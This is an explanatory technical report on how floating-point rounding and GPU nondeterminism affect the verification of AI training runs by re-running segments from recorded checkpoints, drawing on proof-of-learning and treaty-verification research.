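# Floating-point nondeterminism and the cost of re-running AI training to verify it

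## Why a verifier would re-run training, and how computers round numbers

Re-execution is a way to check a claim about how someone trained an AI model. The prover trains the model and keeps a record of the work. The verifier takes a piece of that record, runs the same computation again and checks whether the result matches the recorded one. However, two honest runs of the same training often produce slightly different numbers, because computers round nearly every result of arithmetic on fractions and the rounding depends on the order in which they add. This is usually called floating-point nondeterminism, after floating point, the format computers use to store fractions.

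Companies, regulators and governments might all want such a check. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a small company that pays a cloud service to adapt a large language model to its own data. The company cannot see whether the service cut the training short or planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers regulators, who can learn only so much from questioning a finished model because its developer can hide what it is able to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rival governments. A government may refuse to limit its own AI development unless it can confirm that its rivals are doing the same, because acting alone could put it at a disadvantage.

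In principle, the prover could instead attach a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, and nobody would have to repeat it. But producing such a proof takes too long. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to train a modest image classifier on a single batch of 16 inputs. Re-running the training is cruder, but it takes only about as long as the original run.

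### One training step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in many small steps, each with the same four parts.

In the forward pass, the network computes a prediction for each example in a batch. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts the next token. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The program then computes the loss, a single number that measures how far off the predictions were. The backward pass works back through the network from the loss to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Finally, in the weight update, a program called the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

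The simplest update subtracts a multiple of the gradient: w ← w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Language models mostly use something more elaborate. A common choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η (m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw)

Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for having started at zero, ε prevents division by zero, and λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The averages m and v carry information from one step to the next, so a verifier who has only the weights cannot continue from where the prover was. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a re-run starts, must therefore include the optimizer's state as well as the weights.

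*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights from the company Gensyn, which published the run so that outsiders could audit it. For most of the run, each step used 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, split across 48 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). Each GPU processed six batches of four sequences, summing the gradients as it went, and the GPUs then summed their gradients with one another. The run took 80,957 steps. It was small by the standards of commercial models, but each step involved an enormous number of additions and started from the weights that the previous step produced.

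### The training record

Choi and colleagues call the prover's record a training transcript and write it as T = {D, M, W}. D is the training data in order. M is everything else needed to repeat the training, including the hyperparameters (settings such as η and β₁ that the developer chooses before training), the random seeds and, as far as possible, the software and hardware configuration. W is the series of checkpoints. The prover also hands over the training code. Open-1B provides a practical example of each item.

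| Part of the record | Why a re-run needs it | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | They supply the starting point and the result to compare | One every 100 steps, and a hash for every step |
| Data and their order | Other batches give other gradients | 400 billion tokens, in an order that follows from the seed |
| Random seeds | They fix the initial weights and the shuffling of documents | A single seed, 42 |
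| Hyperparameters | They enter every update | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁸, λ = 0.1, peak learning rate 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Code | It defines the operations and any special rules | The full training code |

Ordinary data-loading software changes the batch order when the number of GPUs changes, so a verifier with a smaller cluster would feed the model text in the wrong order. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by fixing one sequence of text for the whole run before dividing it among the GPUs. A verifier must also reproduce any special rules in the training code. Their code skips five optimizer steps whenever the gradient exceeds a set size, which happened twice in the run. A re-run without that rule would diverge from the original for a reason unrelated to rounding.

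The seed also helps a verifier catch cheating. Choi and colleagues point out that anyone can fabricate a record by declaring that training began at the final weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that a developer could split one large training run into several small ones to stay under a limit. Regenerating the initial weights from the seed helps in both cases, because it lets the verifier confirm that the run started from random numbers.

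The list is longer if the repetition must match in every bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the requirements for inference, which means running a finished model: the type of chip, the exact weights in the number format used, how the work is divided among chips, the versions of all software, and the batch size at each forward pass. With these recorded, outputs on NVIDIA hardware could be reproduced bit for bit, provided that no program lets parallel threads add to the same memory cell in no fixed order. The result covers only inference, but training also includes a forward pass, so a training record is unlikely to need less.

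### Checking a few segments

A verifier with a complete record of a training run could try to check it by repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights. Choi and colleagues reject this method because a government that audited every AI developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. They also note that the method would fail even with that spending, because hardware noise prevents two training runs from producing exactly the same final weights.

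*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made the proposal that shaped later work on treaties. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a short fingerprint of it, in a form that an inspector could retrieve. The developer would keep a transcript of the training. When the inspector asked about a snapshot, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to exactly those weights. The inspector would test it by re-running a few chosen segments, each made up of the training steps between two successive checkpoints. The snapshots limit what a developer can fabricate, because any transcript has to pass through weights that the chips actually held.

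Re-running a segment means loading its first checkpoint, feeding in the recorded batches in the recorded order, and comparing the outcome with the next checkpoint. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, the verifier computes

Ŵᵢ = R(Wᵢ₋₁, Πᵢ, c; M)

and compares Ŵᵢ with the recorded Wᵢ. R is the training procedure, Πᵢ the data of segment i in order, and c the noise that the hardware contributes. Without c, an honest record would always match exactly.

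Each re-run starts from the prover's own checkpoint, so rounding differences build up over only one segment instead of the whole run. Each segment begins where the previous one ended, so if the first starts from properly random weights and every segment is genuine, the final model is genuine. A verifier who tests only a sample of segments can't be certain of this, but testing more of them raises the chance of catching a false one. Open-1B has about 810 segments of 100 steps.

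If provers knew in advance which segments the verifier would check, they could train those honestly and make up the rest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the prover commit first. The prover publishes a cryptographic fingerprint covering the weights, optimizer state and batch order of each checkpoint. A random number that nobody could have known beforehand then selects the segments. *SciCheck* tested this on the training of networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, thousands of times smaller than Open-1B.

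In their survey of verification methods for treaties, Scher and Thiergart call this idea "partial re-running of chip activities". A data-centre operator declares that its chips carried out a certain training run, and an outside party with far less computing power repeats small segments to check whether they match. Scher and Thiergart consider the method powerful because the full record would let the verifier confirm practically any property of the run, from the model's architecture to its data. They rate its feasibility "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to five years to design and implement. They rate the feasibility of keeping the registry of training transcripts "High" and estimate that it would take less than a year.

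Scher and Thiergart use "High" to mean that they know of no major technological hurdle, and "Medium" to mean that the method needs some innovation which fewer than 200 experts could probably deliver in a year. Both ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, so the ratings are better read as a rough ordering than as a forecast. They also stress the difficulty of building a data centre that both sides trust with the model's secrets, which is a separate obstacle from rounding.

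Baker and colleagues call the same method "partial workload re-execution" and caution that nobody yet has good tests for code and data that a prover has designed to pass the check. They also caution that re-execution can verify only declared work, so a state would need other evidence that no chips were used for undeclared work.

### How a computer stores a fraction

All of these schemes end in a comparison between two sets of numbers, and whether an honest prover passes depends on how computers store numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. It has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. For ordinary values,

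x = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m/2ᵖ)

where s is the sign bit, e the stored exponent, m the stored mantissa as a whole number and p the number of mantissa bits. The bias is a constant that lets the format represent small scales as well as large ones. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *HAWKEYE*, list the bit counts of four formats common in AI:

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
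|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

The number after "FP" or "BF" is the total number of bits. More exponent bits widen the range of values, and more mantissa bits space the values more closely. BF16 has the same range as FP32 in half the bits, but less precision. Developers mix the formats within one run. Open-1B, for example, stores its weights in BF16 and the two optimizer averages in FP32. Its optimizer computes each update in FP32, then rounds the new weight to BF16.

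The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles each time the exponent goes up by one. In BF16, neighbouring numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, but 2 apart between 256 and 512, so BF16 cannot represent 257. A program that adds ones in BF16, one at a time, therefore counts correctly to 256 and then stays there. The exact sum, 257, is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds ties to the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0, which is 256. If the program instead adds 512 ones in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it reaches exactly 512. To reduce rounding errors, NVIDIA's matrix units add up products of 16-bit numbers in an FP32 running total, though some error remains.

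### When the order of addition changes the sum

To add two floating-point numbers, a processor shifts the mantissa of the smaller one until both have the same exponent, adds or subtracts the mantissas, adjusts the exponent of the result, and rounds to the nearest value the format can hold. Because the processor rounds after every addition, floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are equal in exact arithmetic.

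Badash and colleagues give an example using three FP16 numbers: a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. The largest finite value in FP16 is a. Its exponent gives a scale of 2¹⁵ and all ten mantissa bits are 1, so it equals 32,768 × (1 + 1023/1024). At this scale, neighbouring values are 2¹⁵⁻¹⁰ = 32 apart.

In the order (a + b) + c:

1. 65504 + (−65504) = 0. FP16 can hold zero, so no rounding takes place.
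2. 0 + 1 = 1, again exact. The result is 1.

In the order a + (b + c):

1. −65504 + 1 = −65503. In binary, 65503 is 1111111111011111, which has 16 significant digits, and FP16 has room for 11 (ten mantissa bits and the leading 1 that the format leaves unwritten). The candidates are −65504, at a distance of 1, and −65472, at a distance of 31. The processor rounds to −65504, and the 1 has vanished.
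2. 65504 + (−65504) = 0. The result is 0.

Both calculations follow the rules of the format. The example is extreme because two large numbers cancel and leave only the part that rounding destroyed. Srivastava and colleagues give a more ordinary example, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in FP32. If the computer adds them from left to right, it gets about 23.3828144. If it adds 0.2 to 10.02 first, it gets 23.3828125. The two sums are neighbours in FP32, less than two millionths apart. Rounded to FP16, they become 23.390625 and 23.375, because the first sum is just above the midpoint between those two values and the second is exactly on it. This rounding makes the difference about 8,000 times as large.

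Differences like this arise constantly in training because each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum, often of thousands of terms. GPUs divide these terms among many parallel units and then combine the partial sums, in a pattern that varies with the chip and the program.

### One changed bit and an honest prover

A verifier would like to compare hashes of checkpoints, which are much smaller than the checkpoints themselves. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, typically 32 bytes, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs that give the same string. Judging by its number formats, an Open-1B checkpoint takes roughly 16 gigabytes (two bytes for each weight and four for each of the two optimizer averages), and the whole run takes about 13 terabytes. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the prover and verifier each arrange their checkpoint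 hashes in a Merkle tree, where every entry is the hash of the entries below it, so the top hash covers the entire run. The runs agree if the top hashes match; otherwise, the parties compare hashes down the tree and soon find the first checkpoint that differs.

A hash shows only whether two inputs are the same, not how close they are. If one weight in 1.6 billion differs in its last bit, the hash of the checkpoint changes as completely as it would for an invented model. A single reordered sum early in training is enough to make the descent through the tree stop at the first affected checkpoint, and the procedure then identifies an honest prover as a cheat. Srivastava and colleagues observed this kind of divergence when they trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU, even though they had fixed the software version and the random seed and switched on the library settings that force deterministic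 algorithms.

The verifier could compare the weights themselves instead of their hashes and accept small differences. The prover would then have to store and hand over full checkpoints, at least for the segments being tested, and a forger would get the same tolerance as an honest prover.

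## Why the same computation can give different bits

Srivastava and colleagues got different results on three types of GPU despite using settings that force deterministic algorithms, because those settings make a program's results repeatable on one machine but not across different kinds of machine. "Deterministic" has at least four meanings, depending on what can change between two runs without changing any bit of the result. Most of the causes of these differences lie in kernels, the GPU programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

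| Property | What may change between the runs | What usually breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | Nothing: the program, inputs and hardware are the same | Parallel threads that add to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive |
| Batch invariance | The number of other inputs in the batch | Kernels that group their additions differently for different input sizes |
| Independence from how the work is split over chips | The number of GPUs and the division of work among them | Partial sums that GPUs compute separately and then add together |
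| Cross-hardware reproducibility | The type of chip | Arithmetic units that add or approximate differently |

New software can change the result too, because it may bring new kernels.

The level of reproducibility a verifier needs depends on its equipment. Run-to-run determinism is enough if the verifier re-runs a segment with the same software and the same type and number of GPUs as the prover. A verifier with a smaller cluster also needs results that don't depend on how the work is split, and a verifier with different chips needs results that are reproducible across hardware.

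### Threads that race to add

A GPU contains many cores that work in parallel (132 in NVIDIA's H100), and each core runs many threads, or separate streams of instructions. Suppose 100 threads each hold one number and the program needs the total. The simplest method is the atomic add, in which each thread adds its number to a shared memory cell as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that no addition is lost, but it does not fix the order of the additions. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Naci Cankaya traces the order to the state of the chip at that moment, including which threads are waiting for memory, what the cache holds and whether the chip is slowing down to cool.

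Even a short sum can give many different totals, depending on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. The exact sum is zero, but adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), measured the effect on GPUs. They generated 100 lists of a million 64-bit numbers and summed each list 10,000 times, using atomic adds to combine the partial sums. The totals differed from a fixed-order sum by a few parts in 10¹⁴, and the differences followed a bell curve. When the threads added every number atomically, the differences no longer followed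 a bell curve. Shanmugavelu and colleagues could not explain the new shape, because NVIDIA keeps the details of its scheduler secret. A verifier who assumes bell-shaped noise could therefore set the wrong tolerance.

A program can avoid the race by fixing the order of the additions in advance. The threads add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, until one thread adds the remaining sums in a set order. For plain sums, this adds little time. On two NVIDIA GPUs, the fastest deterministic method that Shanmugavelu and colleagues tried was within 5% of the fastest method with atomic adds, and on an AMD GPU it was slightly faster. Adding every number atomically took more than 100 times as long as either.

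Some operations are harder to rearrange, and one of them is enough to make training unrepeatable. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph neural network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects with the help of the citations between them. They kept everything fixed except one operation, index_add, which uses atomic adds to add numbers into positions given by an index. After ten passes through the data, all 1,000 models had different weights, although their losses were similar. If a prover had submitted one of these models and a verifier had compared its hash with that of any other, the verifier would have rejected it.

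Runs can also differ without any atomic adds. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has an optional feature that times several algorithms for convolution, an operation common in image models, and keeps the fastest. Because timings fluctuate, the library may pick different algorithms on successive runs of the same program, even on the same machine, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026).

### How batch size changes the order of addition

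Most matrix multiplication kernels use no atomic adds and produce the same bits each time they run on the same inputs. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was bitwise identical, although thousands of threads were working in parallel.

A second test multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. In exact arithmetic, the other rows would not affect that row's result, but on the GPU the two results differed by as much as 1,669.25. The gap is so large because the example uses large numbers that nearly cancel. If the computer adds the terms in sequence, the running total climbs to about a billion, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart, before it falls back below two million. The same script on the same GPU and software gives a gap of 1,669.25 every time, so the multiplication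 is run-to-run deterministic even though it is not batch-invariant.

The same matrix entry can come out differently at different batch sizes because the library divides the work differently among the GPU's cores. A kernel cuts the output matrix into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles makes only 64 tiles, which would leave more than half of an H100's 132 cores idle. For a small batch, the library may therefore switch to a split-K kernel, in which several cores each add up some of an entry's terms and the kernel then combines their partial sums. A larger batch makes enough tiles for all the cores, so one core again computes each entry's whole sum. Split-K adds the same terms in different groups, so the rounding is different.

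With a small batch, the kernel may also use a different tile size or send a different instruction to the tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrix tiles. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32. For a single row, the fastest kernels often don't use the tensor cores.

Whether split-K also breaks run-to-run determinism depends on how the kernel combines the partial sums. With atomic adds, the order depends on thread scheduling, so the result can change between runs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists split-K as a source of nondeterminism for this reason. But Thinking Machines points out that a kernel can instead add the partial sums in a separate final step with a fixed order, which makes the result repeat exactly for any given batch size.

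Attention, the operation in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones, computes a sum over the text so far for each token. When a model generates text one token at a time, there is little other work to spread over the GPU's cores, so kernels split this sum among them. Some kernels choose the size of the pieces according to how much other work the GPU has, so the result can depend on that work. It can also depend on how the program divides the text. Suppose a kernel processes text in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored tokens separately from new ones. If 80 tokens are stored and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, while the same 128 tokens processed at once need only four. This groups the sums differently, although the text is identical.

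### Why inference servers give varying answers

A chatbot normally draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model computes. At a setting called temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines disputes the common explanation, which is that the answers differ because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, changing the order of addition and hence the rounding.

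The forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic adds. A server that processes many inputs at once usually has enough parallel work without splitting individual sums, and where it does split them, libraries can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The forward pass is therefore run-to-run deterministic, and the same set of requests gives the same set of answers. But a user controls only their own request, and the server batches it with others that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size varies with traffic. Because the kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that their result for one request can change with the batch size, each user's answer depends on how busy the server is. Thread timing does not cause this variation, and servers built on CPUs or on Google's TPU chips would have the same problem.

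Thinking Machines tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly, all 1,000 answers were identical.

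Changing the kernels removed all of the variation, which is strong evidence that batch size caused it on this server. However, the test involved one model and one prompt, and the post's claim is about nearly all inference services. A commercial service may have other sources of variation, such as spreading requests over several types of GPU.

Cankaya's experiments, published in June 2026, also support the claim that the forward pass repeats exactly, and they cover many more models. Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud services and ran two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them or turning on any determinism settings. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared runs by measuring the distance between numbers that the model computed along the way, such as the logarithms of its token probabilities. When the model was generating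 text, Cankaya made it continue with the same tokens in every run, so that one early difference could not change the rest of the text.

The distance was exactly zero when the GPU model, software, number format, division of work and batch size were all fixed. It stayed at zero when the repeat ran on a different physical card of the same model, rented from the other cloud service. Manufacturers switch off defective cores, which can differ from card to card, but every card of a given model has the same number of working cores.

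The exceptions came from models with quantized weights, which developers have compressed to small integers to save memory. A kernel has to convert these back into fractions. Cankaya ran several versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. The version compressed with a method called AWQ repeated exactly. The version compressed with another method, GPTQ, did too, as long as vLLM used its usual conversion kernel, Marlin. When Cankaya turned Marlin off, vLLM fell back on an older kernel, ExLlama, whose source code contains atomic adds, and repeated runs began to differ. This comparison isolates the cause well, since only the kernel changed. The large model Kimi-K2-Thinking also failed to repeat, and Cankaya traced that failure to the conversion of its 4-bit weights.

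Cankaya then varied the batch size and watched what happened to the first input in the batch. The content of the other inputs never made any difference, but their number usually did. How much it mattered depended on the length of the text and on the phase of inference:

- While the model read a prompt, the effect shrank as prompts grew longer, and it disappeared above roughly 4,000 tokens. In this phase, the number of rows in the matrix multiplication is the batch size times the length of the prompt. Long prompts make the matrix so large that the library settles on the same kernel for every batch size.
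- While the model generated text, the number of rows is just the batch size. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results because the library handled them in the same way. These matches became rarer as the text grew, probably because the attention sums became longer and the kernels split them differently.

Cankaya also ranked the causes by the size of the differences they produced. Number format came first, followed by the attention implementation and the GPU model, while batch size had one of the smallest effects. This does not contradict Thinking Machines, because a server keeps the same GPUs and number format for months, but its batch size can change from one moment to the next. A small effect can therefore account for most of the variation users see.

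### Work spread over several GPUs

Large models need more than one GPU, and there are several ways to divide the work. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. During inference, this changes only which GPU computes each sum. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four GPUs and got identical bits.

In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share each layer. Some layers divide cleanly, because each GPU can compute different entries of the output. In others, each GPU holds only part of the terms of every entry. If X is the input, W the matrix of weights and C the number of GPUs, the output is

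XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

where GPU i computes XᵢWᵢ. The GPUs then exchange these partial sums and add them up, an operation called an all-reduce. Changing C changes which terms the computer adds together first.

For example, a single chip that adds 512 ones in BF16, one at a time, gets stuck at 256. If two chips each add half of the ones, they reach 256 apiece, and their results add up to 512. Real GPUs keep running totals in FP32, so the differences are much smaller, but they arise in the same way.

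Zhang and colleagues showed that batch-invariant kernels do not make outputs match when the number of GPUs changes. They gave Qwen3-8B problems from a mathematics competition under twelve configurations, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with three batch sizes. With ordinary kernels, each problem produced twelve different outputs. With the batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines, the average number of different outputs per problem fell only to 7.87. With these kernels, outputs matched across batch sizes on one GPU and on two, but the two-GPU outputs differed from the one-GPU outputs.

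On four or eight GPUs, the outputs depended on batch size again. A likely reason is that four or eight partial sums can be added in several orders. Two partial sums need only one addition, and a + b equals b + a even in floating point. The order depends partly on the route the data takes. GPUs can pass a running total around a ring, for example, or combine their sums in a tree. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* and vLLM's *Reproducibility* both tell users who want repeatable training to always use the ring method.

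### Different chips

Even with the same program, inputs and layout, two types of chip can disagree. Badash and colleagues give a small example in which tensor cores multiply two short lists of FP16 numbers and add up the products:

A = [65504, 1, −65504, 1]

B = [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001]

The products are 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001, so their exact sum is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020, and its L40S returns 0. A chip gets 0.002 if the large products cancel first. It gets 0 if it aligns the small products with 65504 before the large ones cancel, because the last bit of an FP32 number that size is worth about 0.004 and the small products are lost.

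The example proves that the two machines produce different results, but it is less clear that the tensor cores cause the difference. Badash and colleagues also found that tensor cores of the L40S's generation add in the same pattern as those of the A100, and they do not explain how this finding fits with the example. The software that arranged the products may have contributed. Their comparison of the A100's generation with the H100's gives clearer evidence of a hardware difference. For FP16, the older tensor cores add products in groups of eight and the newer ones in groups of sixteen.

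Chips also differ in how they approximate functions. NVIDIA GPUs compute exponentials, reciprocals and square roots in special function units, whose lookup tables vary between generations. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correct rounding for basic operations such as addition, but lets manufacturers approximate exponentials. Cankaya found that the outputs of these units were always repeatable but could differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place.

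Software written for a particular chip can also make results differ. In *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, Icey reported running one compiled program with the same inputs on two types of GPU. The program only multiplied two lists of FP32 numbers and summed the products. The results differed by 2⁻¹⁶ (0.0000152587890625) or 2⁻¹⁵, and one would expect such exact powers of two if only the last bits differed. A reply explained that the library contains separate kernels for different GPU architectures, and that these usually add in different orders.

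NVIDIA guarantees that cuBLAS, its matrix library, will give identical bits on every run only on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of cores, according to a passage from the manual quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. The number of cores matters because a kernel may divide its sums differently depending on how many there are. In a newer library, NVIDIA lets programmers choose among three levels of determinism for sums. The lowest permits atomic adds. The default uses a fixed tree of additions, which gives the same bits on every run on one GPU but may give different bits on another. The highest gives the same bits on different GPUs but is slower.

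### Software versions

A software update can change the result on the same chip. cuBLAS selects a kernel for each matrix multiplication based on the shape of the matrices and the number format, and its selection rules change between versions. Cankaya ran Qwen 2.5 7B on A100 GPUs under versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit. The numbers passed between the model's layers differed by 1–5%. A single rounding to BF16 causes an error of at most about 0.4%, but the differences accumulated from layer to layer. Cankaya attributes them to changes in the set of available kernels that NVIDIA documented in its release notes.

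Some updates leave the bits unchanged. CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical bits in all 29 layers that Cankaya sampled, and the release notes listed no new kernels for the A100. But users can't rely on this in advance, because PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, does not guarantee reproducible results across releases or even individual code changes. A verifier who checks a training run years later will therefore need the prover's old software as well as its old chips, or a way to imitate both.

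### From inference to training

Cankaya tested only inference, and the argument from Thinking Machines is about inference servers. Several of their conclusions do not hold for training.

Re-running inference on the same machine rarely changes the result, mainly because the forward pass doesn't use atomic adds. Training also needs a backward pass, which may use them. PyTorch lists its three fast implementations of attention as deterministic in the forward pass but nondeterministic by default in the backward pass, where at least one uses atomic adds. Cankaya notes that some kernels also use them for the gradients of normalization layers. A re-run of training with default settings can therefore differ from the original even on the same machine. Developers can replace these kernels. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek gives each core its own buffer for attention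 gradients and adds up the buffers in a fixed order.

Varying batch size is less of a problem in training, because the developer sets the batch size in advance and can record it, and no outside traffic changes it. Batch size becomes a problem when the verifier has fewer GPUs than the prover or less memory on each. The gradient of each weight is a sum over every token in the batch, so any change in how the batch is divided regroups that sum. Open-1B, for example, summed six batches on each of its 48 GPUs before combining the results. A verifier with 24 GPUs could process twelve batches on each and cover the same tokens, but the partial sums would be different. Cankaya's finding that batch effects vanish for prompts above 4,000 tokens does not apply to gradients, because it concerns the forward pass, where the results for one input do not include a sum over the others.

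Pipeline parallelism may also change the numbers in training. AMD warns that changing any of the common ways of dividing training among GPUs, including pipeline parallelism, can do this even with everything else fixed. One possible reason is that many training programs shrink the gradient when its overall size exceeds a limit, and computing that size requires a sum over all the layers, which are on different GPUs.

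Reinforcement learning makes training subject to the same problems as inference, because the model generates the answers it trains on. A program scores these answers, and the optimizer makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the generation step isn't batch-invariant, a re-run may produce different answers and so train on different data. The prover can avoid this by recording the generated text, but the probabilities computed for that text may still differ. Developers often generate the text with one program and train with another. Zhang and colleagues found that the two programs assigned different probabilities to the same tokens when generation split each layer across four GPUs and training did not. An update that uses both sets of probabilities depends on the rounding in both programs.

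## How a rounding difference grows during training

Adding the same numbers in a different order usually changes only the last few bits of the result, but in training, an error in one step carries into all later steps. Whether the error fades or grows depends on the shape of the loss around the current weights.

### The error equation

Suppose the prover and the verifier start from the same checkpoint and process the same batches in the same order, using plain gradient descent. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed re-execution as a way to prove that someone had done the work of training a model. They write each step as

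wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg(wₜ) + zₜ

where t counts the steps, g(w) is the gradient at weights w, and z is the noise from the hardware and low-level software. Let w′ and z′ be the verifier's weights and noise, and let d = w′ − w be the difference between the two runs. Subtracting the prover's step from the verifier's gives

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − η[g(w′ₜ) − g(wₜ)] + rₜ

where r = z′ − z is the new rounding noise. While d is small, the two gradients differ by about Hd. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that gives, for each pair of weights, how much the gradient of one changes when the other moves slightly. Therefore

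dₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)dₜ + rₜ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any difference as it is. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derive the same multiplier, I − ηH, for a single small change to the weights.

The Hessian describes how the loss curves. Along a direction in which the curvature is h (strictly, an eigenvector of H), each step multiplies the existing difference by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example:

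| Curvature h | Shape of the loss | Multiplier | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Valley | 0.5 | Halves at each step |
| 0 | Flat | 1 | Stays, while new noise adds to it |
| −0.1 | Ridge | 1.01 | Grows by 1% per step |
| 25 | Very steep valley | −1.5 | Changes sign and grows by 50% per step |

In a valley, both runs move towards the same lowest point and their difference shrinks. On a ridge, they move down opposite sides and the difference grows. It also grows if the valley is too steep for the learning rate, because each step overshoots the bottom and ends higher up the other side. The difference shrinks only when ηh lies between 0 and 2, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss.

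A model has as many of these directions as it has weights. Rounding noise has some component in nearly all of them, including those along which differences grow. After enough steps, the components that grow make up most of the difference.

### An illustrative case

Suppose that each step adds noise of 10⁻⁸ in a growing direction and enlarges the existing difference by 1%. After n steps, the difference is

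dₙ = 10⁻⁸ × (1.01ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

If each training step adds a difference of 10⁻⁸ between two runs and increases the existing difference by 1%, the total difference is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ after 100 steps and about 0.02 after 1,000, which is about 12,000 times larger. If the existing difference did not grow, the total after 1,000 steps would be only 10⁻⁵, and if it shrank by 1% per step, the total would never exceed 10⁻⁶.

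These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the noise always pushes in the same direction, which real noise would not do. But the example shows why reducing the noise helps so little. With a tenth of the noise, the error reaches any given large size only about 230 steps later. A verifier gains much more by eliminating the noise or keeping the number of steps small.

### Where the linear picture fails

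The equation holds only while the two runs are close enough for one Hessian to describe both. Once they reach regions where the loss curves differently, the distance between them depends on how far training moves the weights and can't keep growing exponentially. Even before then, the distance can grow more slowly than it would along the fastest-growing direction, because the directions of growth change from step to step.

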